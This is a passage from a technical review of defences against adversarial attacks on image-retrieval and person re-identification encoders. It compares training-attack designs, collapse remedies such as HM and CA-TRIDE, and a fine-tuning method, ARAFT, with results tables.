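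Most metric attacks need guides, which are reference images whose embeddings set the direction of the attack. The attack moves an image's embedding away from pushing guides, which show the same person, and towards pulling guides, which show someone else. In online training, a random batch may not contain a second photograph of the same person, so GOAT samples both kinds of guide from the training set for each image in the batch. It then computes the attack against the current weights and trains on the attacked images. When no guides are available, GOAT uses SMA instead.

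The stronger version in the table uses four pushing guides and one pulling guide, the farthest image in the batch. It beats the version without guides under every attack, including SMA, the attack used to train the version without guides. On Duke, the guides raise mAP under FNA from 8.16% to 14.12%, but clean mAP falls from 59.44% to 57.07%. Developers whose batches already hold four images of each person can take the guides from the batch.

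More guides may not always be better. Bouniot and colleagues added pushing and pulling guides at the same time, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the number of guides from that of their type. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a triplet loss in its training attack and tests adding a second negative example. This slightly reduced robustness in image captioning and hardly changed it on the other tasks. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the two negatives give the optimisation conflicting directions. FNA may have less of this conflict because all its pulling guides belong to a single identity.

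Online training may protect only against the attack it uses. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (Gong, Huang and Chen, 2021) argues that a model trained on one attack's examples cannot withstand several attacks at once. The GOAT results contradict the strong version of this claim, because the SMA-trained model reaches 21.67% under Metric-IFGSM and 11.77% under FNA, far above the undefended model. But all three attacks add pixel noise within the same budget and work on the same distances, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack, such as colour changes.

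Attacking every batch also slows training, so developers often shorten the attack. *StyleAT* (2026), a defence for face recognition, trains against semantic attacks, which change a face's appearance instead of adding fine noise. It speeds up its attack by running few iterations, and this did not reduce robustness to semantic attacks. The shortcut may be less safe against PGD, which does add fine noise.

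### Attacking the classifier or the distances

Re-ID developers often train with a classification loss, so they can use the standard attack from Mądry and colleagues to raise that loss. But when Bai and colleagues attacked the classification loss of their undefended ResNet-50, mAP fell only from 77.52% to 52.93%, whereas attacking distances brought it below 1%. One would expect an encoder trained against such a weak attack to fail against a stronger one.

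In November 2025, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested this by adversarially training one ResNet-50 with PGD on the classification loss and another with FNA on the distances, then attacking both with ε = 8/255. Each column is for one dataset and the quantity the training attack raised, and each cell gives mAP and Rank-1 in per cent.

| Test | Market-1501, classification loss | Market-1501, distances | Duke, classification loss | Duke, distances |
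|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.24 / 85.48 | 67.20 / 88.00 | 53.60 / 73.70 | 54.47 / 74.55 |
| FNA | 26.18 / 47.86 | 28.38 / 52.26 | 22.34 / 38.59 | 23.76 / 39.27 |
| SMA | 36.32 / 58.22 | 45.38 / 68.74 | 33.40 / 50.72 | 40.40 / 57.99 |
| Metric-IFGSM | 27.86 / 50.36 | 33.97 / 58.52 | 26.48 / 44.03 | 27.04 / 44.21 |

Attacking distances gives better results in every row and also improves clean accuracy. Under FNA, the gain is only 2.2 points of mAP on Market-1501 and 1.4 on Duke. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report the best of three runs, so differences as small as the 0.7 points of Rank-1 on Duke could be noise. The gains under SMA are much larger, at nine and seven points of mAP, and can't come from training on the test attack, since the training attack was FNA.

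So the classification attack is far better for training than its effect on retrieval suggests. A likely reason is that changing the predicted class also requires moving the embedding, even if not in the direction that harms the ranking most. Training against those movements makes the encoder more stable in general.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the classifier. Their evidence is the CIFAR-10 experiment with the refitted last layer, in which ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD fell from 53.1% to 50.2%, a result similar to ResNet-18's.

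The architecture suggests how this could happen. The last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If an attack can easily change some of those numbers, training can lower the loss by giving them small weights, without making the encoder more stable. Retrieval discards the last layer, and Euclidean distance counts every number equally, so the unstable ones affect the ranking. But refitting caused a drop of only about three points, so most of the robustness must have been in the encoder. This fits the small differences under FNA.

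Switching to a distance attack doesn't remove the problem completely, because their training step still includes a classification loss. They therefore add a technique called farthest negative extension softening. It multiplies the finished perturbation by 1.5 and blends the result with the clean image, using a random weight ω between 0.3 and 0.8 for the clean part. If r is the original perturbation, the training image becomes

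$$x+1.5\,(1-\omega)\,r,$$

which means that the encoder sees perturbations at anything from 0.3 to 1.05 times their original strength. The technique also moves a small part of the training label, at most 1%, to the identity towards which the attack pulled the image. On Market-1501, this addition alone raises mAP from 28.38% to 30.98% under FNA and from 45.38% to 49.25% under SMA.

Batch size changed the baseline's results more than the choice between a classification attack and a distance attack did. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues trained the plain distance-attack baseline with batches of 32 and 256 images. The larger batches lowered mAP under FNA from 30.72% to 23.12% and clean mAP from 67.06% to 57.51%. If the number of epochs stays fixed, larger batches mean fewer weight updates, which may explain much of the drop. It therefore makes sense to tune batch size before trying anything more elaborate.

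### Mixing clean and attacked images

Bai and colleagues train on clean and attacked images together, and GOAT trains on attacked images only. Panum and colleagues mix the two within each triplet, with a clean anchor, an attacked positive and a clean negative. Clean images should help preserve clean accuracy, but mixing causes a problem in networks that use batch normalisation, such as ResNets.

A batch normalisation layer rescales each feature by its mean and variance over the training batch and stores running averages of both for use at inference. Attacked and clean images have different feature statistics, so if both go through the same layer, the stored averages fit neither. AdvProp, a 2020 method for classifiers, gives attacked images their own normalisation layers and shares all other weights. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning With Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2023)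 extends this method to embeddings as MDProp. The deployed encoder keeps only the normalisation layers for clean images, so the extra layers add no computation at query time.

MDProp can also use several kinds of attacked image, each with its own layers. Some attacks move an image's embedding towards that of one image from another class. Others move it towards several classes at once, aiming to reach regions of the embedding space where classes overlap and the encoder makes mistakes even without an attack. The table gives R@1 in per cent for ResNet-50 encoders, on clean images and under attack with ε = 0.01.

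| Training | CUB, clean / attacked | Cars, clean / attacked | SOP, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.80 / 32.96 | 81.68 / 51.98 | 78.09 / 54.60 |
| Adversarial, shared layers | 61.73 / 38.88 | 80.02 / 52.42 | – |
| One additional set of layers | 63.69 / 58.80 | 82.37 / 79.11 | 77.36 / 71.96 |
| Two additional sets, five targets in the second | 65.75 / 57.27 | 83.81 / 80.25 | 78.70 / 71.89 |

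With two additional sets of layers, clean accuracy is higher than after standard training on all three datasets, which is rare for a method that trains on attacked images. The separate layers seem to cause the gain. When Singh and colleagues used shared layers to train on clean images and images attacked towards several classes at once, clean accuracy did not improve and robustness stayed near that of ordinary adversarial training. With a separate set of layers for the attacked images, a similar mixture gave a clean R@1 of 64.71% on CUB, against 62.80% after standard training. Running clean images through a set meant for attacked images also lowered R@1, by 0.7 or 1.8 points depending on the set.

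The robust accuracies are much less reliable because the test attack was weak. The undefended encoder kept 32.96% accuracy on CUB, while Panum and colleagues' attack reduced theirs to about 4% at the same budget. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the settings. The test attack takes 20 steps, but it pulls each image towards a single target instead of pushing it away from its own class. The training attack takes one step, and the adversarial-training baseline gains only 0.4 points on Cars, where Panum and colleagues gained more than 30.

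A convincing test would use SMA or FNA and compute the gradients through the clean layers, because the deployed encoder uses those layers. Until someone runs that test, MDProp is better supported as a way to improve clean accuracy than as a defence. The remedy also doesn't apply to vision transformers such as DINOv2, which normalise each image separately and so have no batch statistics to mix.

### Training several encoders together

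Ke's own proposal, Ensemble Adversarial Training (January 2025), combines mixing with several encoders. It splits the training data into as many parts as there are encoders, and each encoder trains on all parts but one, so that their weaknesses differ. The training attack adds up the gradients from all the encoders and looks for a perturbation that moves the image's embedding in every one of them. Each encoder then lowers

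$$\beta L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\beta)L_{\text{attacked}},$$

where β sets the weight of the clean images. The training attack uses a budget of 16/255, twice the budget in the test.

With MobileNetV2 encoders, replacing a single adversarially trained encoder with the ensemble raised robust R@1 from 17.98% to 24.02% on CUB, from 14.15% to 22.80% on Cars, and from 38.06% to 43.16% on In-Shop. Clean R@1 changed by at most two points on CUB and In-Shop. On Cars it rose from 39.97% to 54.68%, mainly because the single encoder had done badly compared with the 51.40% reached with no defence.

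Combining several models doesn't by itself make them robust. On CUB, three models that Ke trained separately and combined by voting reached only 17.91% under attack. Attacking the encoders jointly during training raised this to 21.46%, and splitting the data raised it to 24.02%.

Each encoder predicts a label, and the most common label wins. Ke chose voting over averaging because a vote has no gradient for an attacker to follow. This is a reason for caution because it risks gradient masking. An attacker can ignore the vote and attack the encoders' summed distances, as the training procedure does. But Ke also found that each encoder on its own was more robust than the competing defences, so the vote cannot account for the whole gain.

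A vote among encoders is of little use for retrieval, because a search has to return a ranking. The system would need to combine the encoders' distances instead, for instance by averaging them, and an attacker can compute the gradient of an average.

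## Setting the attack's strength without collapsing the embedding

A training attack that is too weak adds little robustness to the encoder, but one that raises the triplet loss as far as the budget allows may lead to model collapse. Zhou, Wang and colleagues observed this collapse when they applied Mądry and colleagues' min-max training directly to retrieval, and Zhou and Patel observed the same. The main remedies date from 2020 to 2024.

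### Why a full attack makes embeddings converge

In a collapsed encoder, both distances in every triplet are close to zero, so hardness is also close to zero and the loss is close to the margin γ. A strong attack can push a working encoder's loss above γ, and training can then reduce the loss by drawing all the embeddings together.

Suppose training multiplies every distance by a factor s, including the distances between attacked images. A triplet that has hardness h after the attack then has the loss

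$$L(s)=\max(0,\;\gamma+s\,h).$$

A smaller s lowers the loss when h is positive, and a larger s lowers it when h lies between −γ and 0. Training on attacked triplets therefore tends to draw embeddings together when hardness is mostly above zero and to spread them out when it is mostly below. This is a simplification, because embeddings of length one can only crowd into a small region of the sphere, but it helps explain why most of the remedies stop the attack at or below zero hardness.

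Consider a triplet with a margin of 0.2, in which the positive lies 0.6 from the anchor and the negative 0.9. Its hardness is −0.3 and its loss is 0. If a full attack changes the distances to 0.8 and 0.75, the hardness rises to 0.05 and the loss to 0.25. A collapsed encoder would have a loss of 0.2 on the same triplet, so collapsing the embedding would lower the loss.

PGD can't start on this triplet by following the gradient of the loss, because both the loss and its gradient are zero. The attack has to increase the hardness directly. For the same reason, Kira and colleagues attack a ranking score without the cut-off at zero. With the cut-off, the attack would leave the most confidently correct queries unchanged.

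### How to recognise collapse during training

Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, track the mean distance between embeddings in each batch, written d̄, along with the separability

$$\frac{d(a,n)-d(a,p)}{\bar d}.$$

Separability is the hardness with its sign reversed, divided by the mean distance. The division matters because hardness approaches zero as an embedding shrinks, even if the distances are still in the correct order. On CUB, ordinary training increased separability without reducing the mean distance. Under full adversarial training, the mean distance fell sharply and separability fluctuated around zero, mostly below it.

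Clean R@1 confirms the collapse: one of Zhou and Patel's collapsed encoders scored 0.8% on CUB, about the same as guessing among the test set's 100 species. An attack could raise the cosine similarity of two arbitrary images to 1.000, but the largest shift it could cause in any embedding was 0.000.

An encoder whose embeddings never move can look stable, so robustness scores may miss a collapse. The papers in this line of work report an Empirical Robustness Score (ERS), which averages ten attack measurements and runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better. A collapsed encoder scored 29.7, while a working encoder from the same series of experiments scored 29.6. Interpreting the ERS therefore requires looking at clean R@1 as well.

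A training loss that settles near the margin is another warning sign, but not proof, because an attack that brings every triplet to zero hardness produces the same value. These checks also don't detect dimensional collapse, in which the distances between embeddings can remain large. *CouCE* (2026) describes it as embeddings falling into a low-dimensional subspace and becoming harder to tell apart.

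### Moving every embedding as far as possible

The Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST), from Zhou, Wang and colleagues, avoids collapse by not attacking the triplet loss at all. Instead, it applies the embedding-shift attack to each of the three images:

$$r_X^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in\Gamma}\,d(X+r,\,X),\qquad L_{\mathrm{EST}}=L\bigl(\phi(A+r_A^{*}),\,\phi(P+r_P^{*}),\,\phi(N+r_N^{*})\bigr).$$

The aim, as with Panum and colleagues' penalty, is an encoder whose embeddings no attack can move far.

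The movement has no fixed direction. In the triplet above, the attack may change the positive's distance from the anchor from 0.6 to 0.8, which makes the triplet harder, or to 0.4, which makes it easier. On average, hardness barely changes, so collapse is less likely, but much of the attack is wasted. The training gradients can also point the wrong way. For example, if the attack carries the anchor past the negative, pushing the negative away from the anchor may push it towards the anchor's own class.

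On CUB, an undefended ResNet-18 has a clean R@1 of 53.9% and an ERS of 3.8. EST with eight PGD steps lowered R@1 to 37.1% and raised ERS to 7.9. Increasing the attack to 32 steps made both worse, with an R@1 of 8.5% and an ERS of 5.3. The method did better on SOP, where 32 steps gave an R@1 of 46.0% and an ERS of 31.7, compared with 62.9% and 4.0 for the undefended encoder.

Leaving the anchor clean gives the gradients a stable reference point. With this one change, ERS rose from 5.3 to 26.6 on CUB and from 31.7 to 47.2 on SOP, and clean R@1 improved slightly on both.

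Zhou, Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the embedding shift directly, as in the third of Panum and colleagues' formulations. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, the penalty limited the shift under attack to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for their Anti-Collapse Triplet method. But it scored lower on both ERS (59.0 against 67.7) and clean R@1 (71.2% against 79.4%). They suspect that an encoder can reduce the shift by shrinking the whole embedding space. Training with such a penalty therefore calls for monitoring the mean distance as well.

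### Pulling the positive and the negative together

The Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT) gives the attack a direction. The attack alters the positive and the negative so that their embeddings come as close together as possible, and training then separates them again:

$$(r_p^{*},r_n^{*})=\arg\min_{r_p,r_n\in\Gamma}d(P+r_p,\,N+r_n),\qquad L_{\mathrm{ACT}}=L\bigl(\phi(A),\,\phi(P+r_p^{*}),\,\phi(N+r_n^{*})\bigr).$$

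If the attack succeeds completely, the positive and the negative coincide, so they are equally far from the anchor. Hardness is then zero and the loss equals the margin. In the example, both might end up 0.75 from the anchor, giving a loss of 0.2 instead of the 0.25 under the full attack. Because the anchor stays clean, the gradients mostly move the positive towards a reliable reference and the negative away from it.

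With 32 steps on CUB, ACT reaches an ERS of 33.9, far above EST, but its clean R@1 is only 27.5%, about half the undefended value. A larger network, ResNet-50, does slightly better when trained the same way, with a clean R@1 of 31.7% and an ERS of 36.2.

ACT needs an attack strong enough to bring the two embeddings together, because otherwise training has little to separate. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with a single FGSM step, the ERS on CUB fell from 33.9 to 18.9, while clean R@1 rose to 31.4%.

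### Stopping at a chosen hardness

Zhou and Patel's Hardness Manipulation (HM) raises the hardness directly but only as far as a chosen value, the destination hardness H_D. The attack may alter all three images, and it minimises

$$\max\bigl(0,\;H_D-H(A+r_a,\,P+r_p,\,N+r_n)\bigr)^2,$$

where H is the hardness. Once the triplet is harder than H_D, this expression and its gradient are zero, so the attack stops. A destination of 2, the highest possible hardness, gives the full min-max attack. Setting the destination to the triplet's own hardness gives ordinary training.

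The early stop doesn't make the individual steps weaker. Before the triplet reaches its destination, the direction that lowers the expression is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial r}(H_D-H)^2=2(H_D-H)\frac{\partial H}{\partial r}.$$

The factor 2(H_D − H) is positive, and PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so each step is the same as a step that maximises hardness.

Zhou and Patel first set the destination to the hardness of a second clean triplet with the same anchor, drawn by a different sampler (the rule that selects triplets from a batch). Random sampling ignores distances. Semihard sampling takes negatives that are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin γ, so hardness lies between −γ and 0. Softhard sampling picks hard positives and hard negatives, though not always the hardest. Before metric training, the mean hardness on CUB was −0.164 for random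 triplets, −0.126 for semihard and −0.085 for softhard.

When the attack started from random triplets, a semihard destination raised the ERS from 3.8 to 35.1, with a clean R@1 of 27.0%, while a softhard destination collapsed the encoder. The two destinations differ in mean hardness by only about 0.04, so there is little room for error. But the hardness of softhard triplets also varies much more, so the difference in means doesn't fully explain the collapse.

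A fixed number is a simpler destination. The next table gives results on CUB for softhard training triplets and eight PGD steps. The last row instead uses a rule that changes the destination during training.

| Destination hardness | Clean R@1 (%) | ERS |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| −0.1 | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 29.7 |
| Gradual, from −0.2 towards 0 | 38.0 | 32.4 |

Setting the attack's destination hardness to zero collapses the encoder, but ACT also aims for zero hardness and does not collapse. Zhou and Patel point out that ACT follows different gradients and that its fixed anchor makes the attack harder to optimise. Many ACT triplets therefore probably stop short of zero hardness. If so, ACT avoids collapse partly because its attack is inefficient.

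#### Raising the destination gradually

Strong attacks early in training can prevent the encoder from learning a useful embedding. Later the triplets become easier, and a destination taken from another clean triplet becomes too weak. The Linear Gradual Adversary therefore sets the destination from the loss of the previous training step, written ℓ:

$$H_D=-\gamma\,\frac{\min(u,\ell)}{u}.$$

Zhou and Patel set u equal to the margin, so the destination is the negative of the previous loss, with a lower limit of −0.2. The attack stops early when the loss is high, and the destination moves towards zero as the loss falls.

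In the example, a previous loss of 0.1 gives a destination of −0.1. The attack raises the hardness from −0.3 to about −0.1, perhaps with distances of 0.7 and 0.8, and stops at a loss of 0.1. The full attack would have continued to 0.25.

The rule may be less gradual than it sounds. If every attack reaches its destination, each new loss is 0.2 minus the previous one, so the loss can hold steady only at 0.1. Zhou and Patel observed the loss settling at about half the margin and attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, but the rule alone could produce the same result. With the loss near 0.1, the destination stays near −0.1 for much of training.

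This would explain why a constant destination of −0.1 does about as well as the gradual rule. With 32 steps, the gradual rule gives a slightly higher clean R@1 than the constant (36.5% versus 34.7%) but slightly less robustness (an ERS of 35.9 versus 37.0). A developer can reasonably start with the constant, which is simpler, and try the gradual rule if clean accuracy is too low.

Setting u to its theoretical maximum of 2.2 removes the limit on the loss and makes the attacks much stronger from the start. With eight steps, this raised the ERS from 32.4 to 36.1 but lowered clean R@1 from 38.0% to 34.8%.

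#### Keeping the attacked anchor near its original

The triplet loss separates classes but doesn't protect the ranking of images within a class, which some attacks try to change. Zhou and Patel therefore add an intra-class term:

$$L_{\mathrm{ICS}}=\lambda\max\bigl(0,\;d(a,\tilde a)-d(a,p)\bigr).$$

Here a and p are the clean anchor and positive, and ã is the attacked anchor. The loss is zero when ã is closer to a than p is. The weight λ is 0.5 on CUB and Cars and 0.05 on SOP. ACT can't use this term because it never attacks the anchor.

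The benefit depends on the dataset. With eight steps on Cars, the term raised the ERS from 42.4 to 47.9 and reduced clean R@1 by 1.5 points. With 32 steps on CUB, it raised the ERS by only 0.1 and reduced clean R@1 by 1.6 points. The constant destination without this term reached a higher ERS on CUB than HM with both additions (37.0 against 36.0), with similar clean R@1 (34.7% against 34.9%). A one-point difference could be noise, but these results give little reason to use both additions on CUB.

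The term also makes the embedding more likely to collapse. With eight steps on CUB, it raised the cosine similarity an attack can create between two arbitrary images from 0.57 to 0.81. Doubling λ raised that similarity to 0.91. This makes sense because a collapsed encoder has an intra-class loss of zero.

Zhou and Patel also tried adding the ordinary triplet loss on clean images, which improved clean R@1 but drastically reduced robustness for both HM and ACT. Mixing clean and attacked images therefore does not remove the need to set the attack's strength.

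### Attacking anchors and candidates in alternate batches

An attack that alters all three images and stops at a set hardness has to move each embedding only a little, which Tian and colleagues regard as a weakness. Suppose the anchor lies on a straight line between the positive and the negative, and the attack has to raise the hardness from −0.3 to −0.1. If only the anchor moves, it must travel 0.1, ending that much farther from the positive and closer to the negative. If all three embeddings move equally, each travels only 0.05. The encoder then trains on smaller movements than it may face from an attacker who alters only the query.

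Tian and colleagues' method, CA-TRIDE, attacks only the candidates (the positives and negatives) in one batch and only the anchors in the next. They measured larger average shifts per image than with HM, especially late in training.

These larger shifts quickly lead to collapse. Without a safeguard, clean R@1 on CUB was 4.4% when the attack altered only candidates, 7.8% when it altered only anchors and 0.8% when it alternated. CA-TRIDE therefore monitors a quantity called collapseness, which is a weighted version of the batch's average hardness:

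$$C=\frac{\sum_i w_i^{p}\,d(a_i,p_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{p}}-\frac{\sum_i w_i^{n}\,d(a_i,n_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{n}},\qquad w_i^{p}=\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\bigl[d(a_i,p_i)-\min_j d(a_j,p_j)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The weights for the negatives have the same form. Closer pairs get more weight, and λ controls how much more. When λ is zero, C is the ordinary mean hardness. This λ is unrelated to the weight of the intra-class term.

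Suppose a batch has two triplets, with both positives 0.6 from their anchors, one negative at 0.55 and the other at 0.9. The mean hardness is −0.125, which looks safe. But with λ = 10, the distant negative has a weight of only 0.03, so the weighted negative distance is 0.56 and the collapseness C is 0.04. A positive value signals that collapse is approaching. C is positive here because nearly all the weight falls on the triplet that is already in the wrong order, while the mean hardness weights both triplets equally.

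In candidate batches, the attack minimises max(0, −C), so it stops when C reaches zero. In anchor batches, the attack adds a term that pulls the anchor towards the nearer half of the negatives and away from its own clean position, which can carry the attack past C = 0. Training on anchor batches also adds a loss that separates the nearer half of the positives from the nearer half of the negatives.

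Tian and colleagues compared collapseness with plain hardness as the guide for the attack, and the encoder collapsed only with hardness. They set λ to 10 on CUB, 9.5 on Cars and 2 on SOP, choosing the values that brought clean R@1 closest to HM's. This makes the robustness scores easier to compare, but it also means that each new dataset needs its own search.

In the ablation on CUB, CA-TRIDE without the two terms for the nearest images has a clean R@1 of 32.7% and an ERS of 33.3, both below HM's. Adding only the attack term raises them to 34.6% and 38.4, almost matching the full method. The advantage over HM therefore depends on aiming the anchor at nearby negatives, since alternating batches and a collapse guard alone don't produce it.

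The final embedding is also very compact. On CUB, the average distance is 0.287 between images of different species and 0.226 between images of the same species. For unit-length embeddings, a distance of 0.287 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96. The encoder hasn't collapsed, since the order of the distances still carries information. But it uses only a small part of the available space. A system that accepts matches below a fixed distance would need a new threshold, and storing the embeddings at low precision could reduce accuracy more than usual.

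### Comparing the four methods

Each cell in the next table gives clean R@1 (in per cent) and ERS. All encoders are ResNet-18s, trained and tested with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | PGD steps in training | CUB | Cars | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 53.9 / 3.8 | 62.5 / 3.6 | 62.9 / 4.0 |
| EST | 32 | 8.5 / 5.3 | 30.7 / 7.3 | 46.0 / 31.7 |
| ACT | 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 47.5 / 50.8 |
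| HM, gradual, with intra-class term | 32 | 34.9 / 36.0 | 60.2 / 46.0 | 46.8 / 61.6 |
| CA-TRIDE | 16 | 34.9 / 38.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 | 48.3 / 62.4 |

Tian and colleagues give the undefended model's clean R@1 on CUB as 58.9%, but the other clean scores in that row match those in the earlier papers, so the 58.9% is probably a misprint.

HM improves substantially on ACT on all three datasets, in clean accuracy on CUB and Cars and in robustness on SOP. CA-TRIDE improves on HM by only 0.8 to 2.6 points of ERS, though it needs half as many attack steps. On CUB, CA-TRIDE does worse than HM when an attack moves the query towards the nearest image of another class, with an R@1 of 22.6% compared with 27.3%.

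A model with an ERS of 38.6 is still far from safe. Under the embedding-shift attack, R@1 on CUB is 11.1% for ACT, 17.9% for HM and 21.6% for CA-TRIDE, so even with the best of these methods, nearly four in five attacked queries return a wrong top result.

The number of PGD steps during training matters as much as the choice of method. These CUB results again show clean R@1 and ERS.

| PGD steps in training | ACT | HM, gradual, with intra-class term |
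|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.5 / 5.8 | 45.2 / 15.2 |
| 4 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 24.6 |
| 8 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 37.2 / 33.5 |
| 16 | 28.6 / 34.7 | 35.5 / 36.0 |
| 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 34.9 / 36.0 |

With steps of 1/255, an attack of two or four steps can't use the full budget, so those rows reflect a smaller budget as well as a shorter search. From eight steps on, the gains soon level off. HM benefits more from short attacks because each of its steps raises the hardness directly. Eight steps is a sensible first choice.

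### How triplet sampling affects the result

In the comparison, ACT uses random triplets, HM uses softhard ones, and CA-TRIDE uses semihard ones within a range that narrows during training. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that HM's high clean R@1 comes largely from softhard sampling and not from their own contribution. The effect is clear in the following CUB results (again clean R@1 and ERS), where only the sampler changes.

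| Training triplets | ACT, 32 steps | HM, gradual, with intra-class term, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.5 / 33.9 | 25.7 / 40.2 |
| Semihard | 20.3 / 39.4 | – |
| Softhard | 39.4 / 24.2 | 37.2 / 33.5 |
| Distance-weighted | 18.5 / 12.6 | – |

Switching from random to softhard triplets raises clean R@1 by about 12 points with either method and lowers ERS by 7 to 10 points. By comparison, HM and CA-TRIDE differ by only 2.6 points of ERS on CUB. ACT with semihard triplets has a higher ERS than CA-TRIDE (39.4 against 38.6), but few users would accept its clean R@1 of 20.3%.

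HM does improve on ACT when both use the same sampler. With softhard triplets and 32 steps, the gradual version of HM without the intra-class term has a clean R@1 of 36.5% and an ERS of 35.9, compared with 39.4% and 24.2 for ACT. HM therefore gains nearly 12 points of ERS and loses about three points of clean R@1. With random triplets, HM is also more robust than ACT but has lower clean accuracy, so much of its apparent advantage on both measures comes from the sampler.

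Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute ACT's results to how easily the attack can bring the positive and the negative together. In semihard triplets, the two are already at similar distances from the anchor, so the attack usually succeeds and produces errors for training to correct. In softhard triplets, they start farther apart.

Their explanation for the poor result with distance-weighted sampling is less convincing. They suggest that this sampler, which chooses negatives so that near and far ones appear about equally often, picks very distant negatives. But Zhou and Patel measured a mean hardness of 0.043 for its triplets before metric training, almost the same as for the hardest negatives in the batch.

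A poor choice of sampler can also cause collapse in a method that normally avoids it. With distance-weighted triplets, EST reached a clean R@1 of 6.3% on CUB. An attack could raise the cosine similarity of two arbitrary images to 1.000 but could shift an embedding by only 0.013, as in a collapsed encoder. EST's ERS was nevertheless 20.6, nearly four times as high as with random triplets.

It therefore makes sense to choose the sampler before tuning the attack, and to check for collapse again if the sampler changes. Softhard triplets with a destination of −0.1 are a good starting point for preserving clean accuracy. Random triplets suit systems where robustness matters more.

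### Defences since 2025

More recent defences have mostly moved away from controlling triplet hardness. Ke's 2025 ensemble uses the proxy anchor loss, which compares images with one learned representative per class instead of forming triplets. Ke also gives a different reason why adversarial training is difficult for embeddings. Training may fail to converge because each image's target is another embedding that moves as the encoder learns, unlike the fixed target in classification. *CouCE* notes that losses using class representatives can still lead to dimensional collapse.

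Other researchers start from large pretrained encoders. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders by shifting the query's embedding as far as possible and then searching 15,000 COCO photographs. In the examples shown, the best of these encoders still found images with the right content, while the similarity models DreamSim and LipSim did not. The examples are too few to measure accuracy, but they suggest that the approach carries over to retrieval.

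A pretrained encoder can also protect against collapse more directly. FARE, a method for fine-tuning CLIP, trains the attacked image's embedding to stay close to the original, frozen model's embedding of the clean image. These targets are fixed and already spread out, so drawing all embeddings together would raise the loss. The triplet loss has no fixed targets because it depends only on the distances between embeddings that can all move. Kira and colleagues combine FARE's targets with a ranking loss in their 2026 method for place recognition, but they still check for collapse during training.

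## Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder within a fixed loss of accuracy

The encoders compared so far started from ImageNet weights and learned retrieval and robustness together. A developer in 2026 often starts instead from a released encoder that already retrieves very well, so users would notice any drop in clean accuracy. The aim is to gain as much robustness as possible while losing no more than a fixed amount of clean accuracy.

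One example is visual place recognition, which locates a camera by retrieving photographs with known positions. SuperVLAD and BoQ, two of the most accurate models for this task, each combine DINOv2 image features into one embedding. Kira and colleagues attacked the queries of both models with 20 PGD steps and a budget of only 1/255. R@1 on all four test datasets fell to 0.0% for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2% for BoQ.

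Their defence, anchored rank-adversarial fine-tuning (ARAFT), was published in November 2026. It fine-tunes a released model and allows a loss of at most five points of clean R@1 on the validation set, a limit set in advance. Earlier work on retrieval defences reported the loss of clean accuracy but set no such limit.

### The three parts of the loss

An ARAFT batch holds 20 places with four images each, and the first image of each place serves as the query x. The developer finds the query's hardest positive p⁺, which is the image of the same place with the most distant embedding, and the five nearest images of other places, N. A five-step PGD attack then pushes the query away from p⁺ and towards the nearest negative, which gives the attacked query x̃. The encoder trains on

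$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}+\lVert\phi_\theta(\tilde x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where φ_θ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is a frozen copy of the released one.

The first term is the metric loss that the original models trained with, applied to the unaltered images. The second penalises an attacked query that ranks a negative above the hardest positive. A true rank has no useful gradient, so Kira and colleagues replace it with a soft rank. Writing q for the embedding of the attacked query, they use

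$$\tilde r=1+\sum_{n\in N}\sigma\!\left(\frac{d(q,p^+)-d(q,n)}{\tau}\right),\qquad L_{\text{rank}}=4\tau^2\ln\!\left(1+e^{(\tilde r-1.5)/\tau}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function and τ = 0.05. Each negative adds nearly 1 to the soft rank if it is clearly closer than the positive and nearly 0 if it is clearly farther away. Suppose the positive lies 0.60 from the query and the negatives at 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The soft rank is 1.87 and the loss is 0.074. If the nearest negative moves out to 0.65, the soft rank drops to 1.41 and the loss to 0.0015.

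Training uses the hardest positive because more of the attacked queries then contribute to the loss. Protecting the closest positive would be enough for a search to succeed, since any positive can come first. However, the loss for the closest positive is close to zero as soon as that positive is safe, so most queries would contribute almost nothing to training.

The third term, the anchor, keeps the attacked query's embedding close to the frozen encoder's embedding of the clean query, as in FARE. This counters the attack regardless of which positives and negatives are in the batch. It also limits changes to clean embeddings, because when the perturbation is zero, the term is the distance between the clean query's new and old embeddings.

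### Schedule and collapse check

Training uses no attacks in the first epoch, then raises the perturbation budget linearly from 0.4/255 to 4/255 over the next five. A gradual start helps because, according to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning delays a non-robust pretrained model's adaptation to the new task and leaves it with a worse result. Whether the delay fully explains the worse result is still an open question.

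A frozen copy of the encoder also makes collapse easy to detect. After each validation, Kira and colleagues find the ten nearest neighbours of each of 256 fixed images with both the frozen encoder and the current one. They stop training if the two sets overlap by less than 15% on average. Unlike the mean distance between embeddings, this check responds to changes in the order of the results, so it could also detect a dimensional collapse.

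### Choosing a checkpoint

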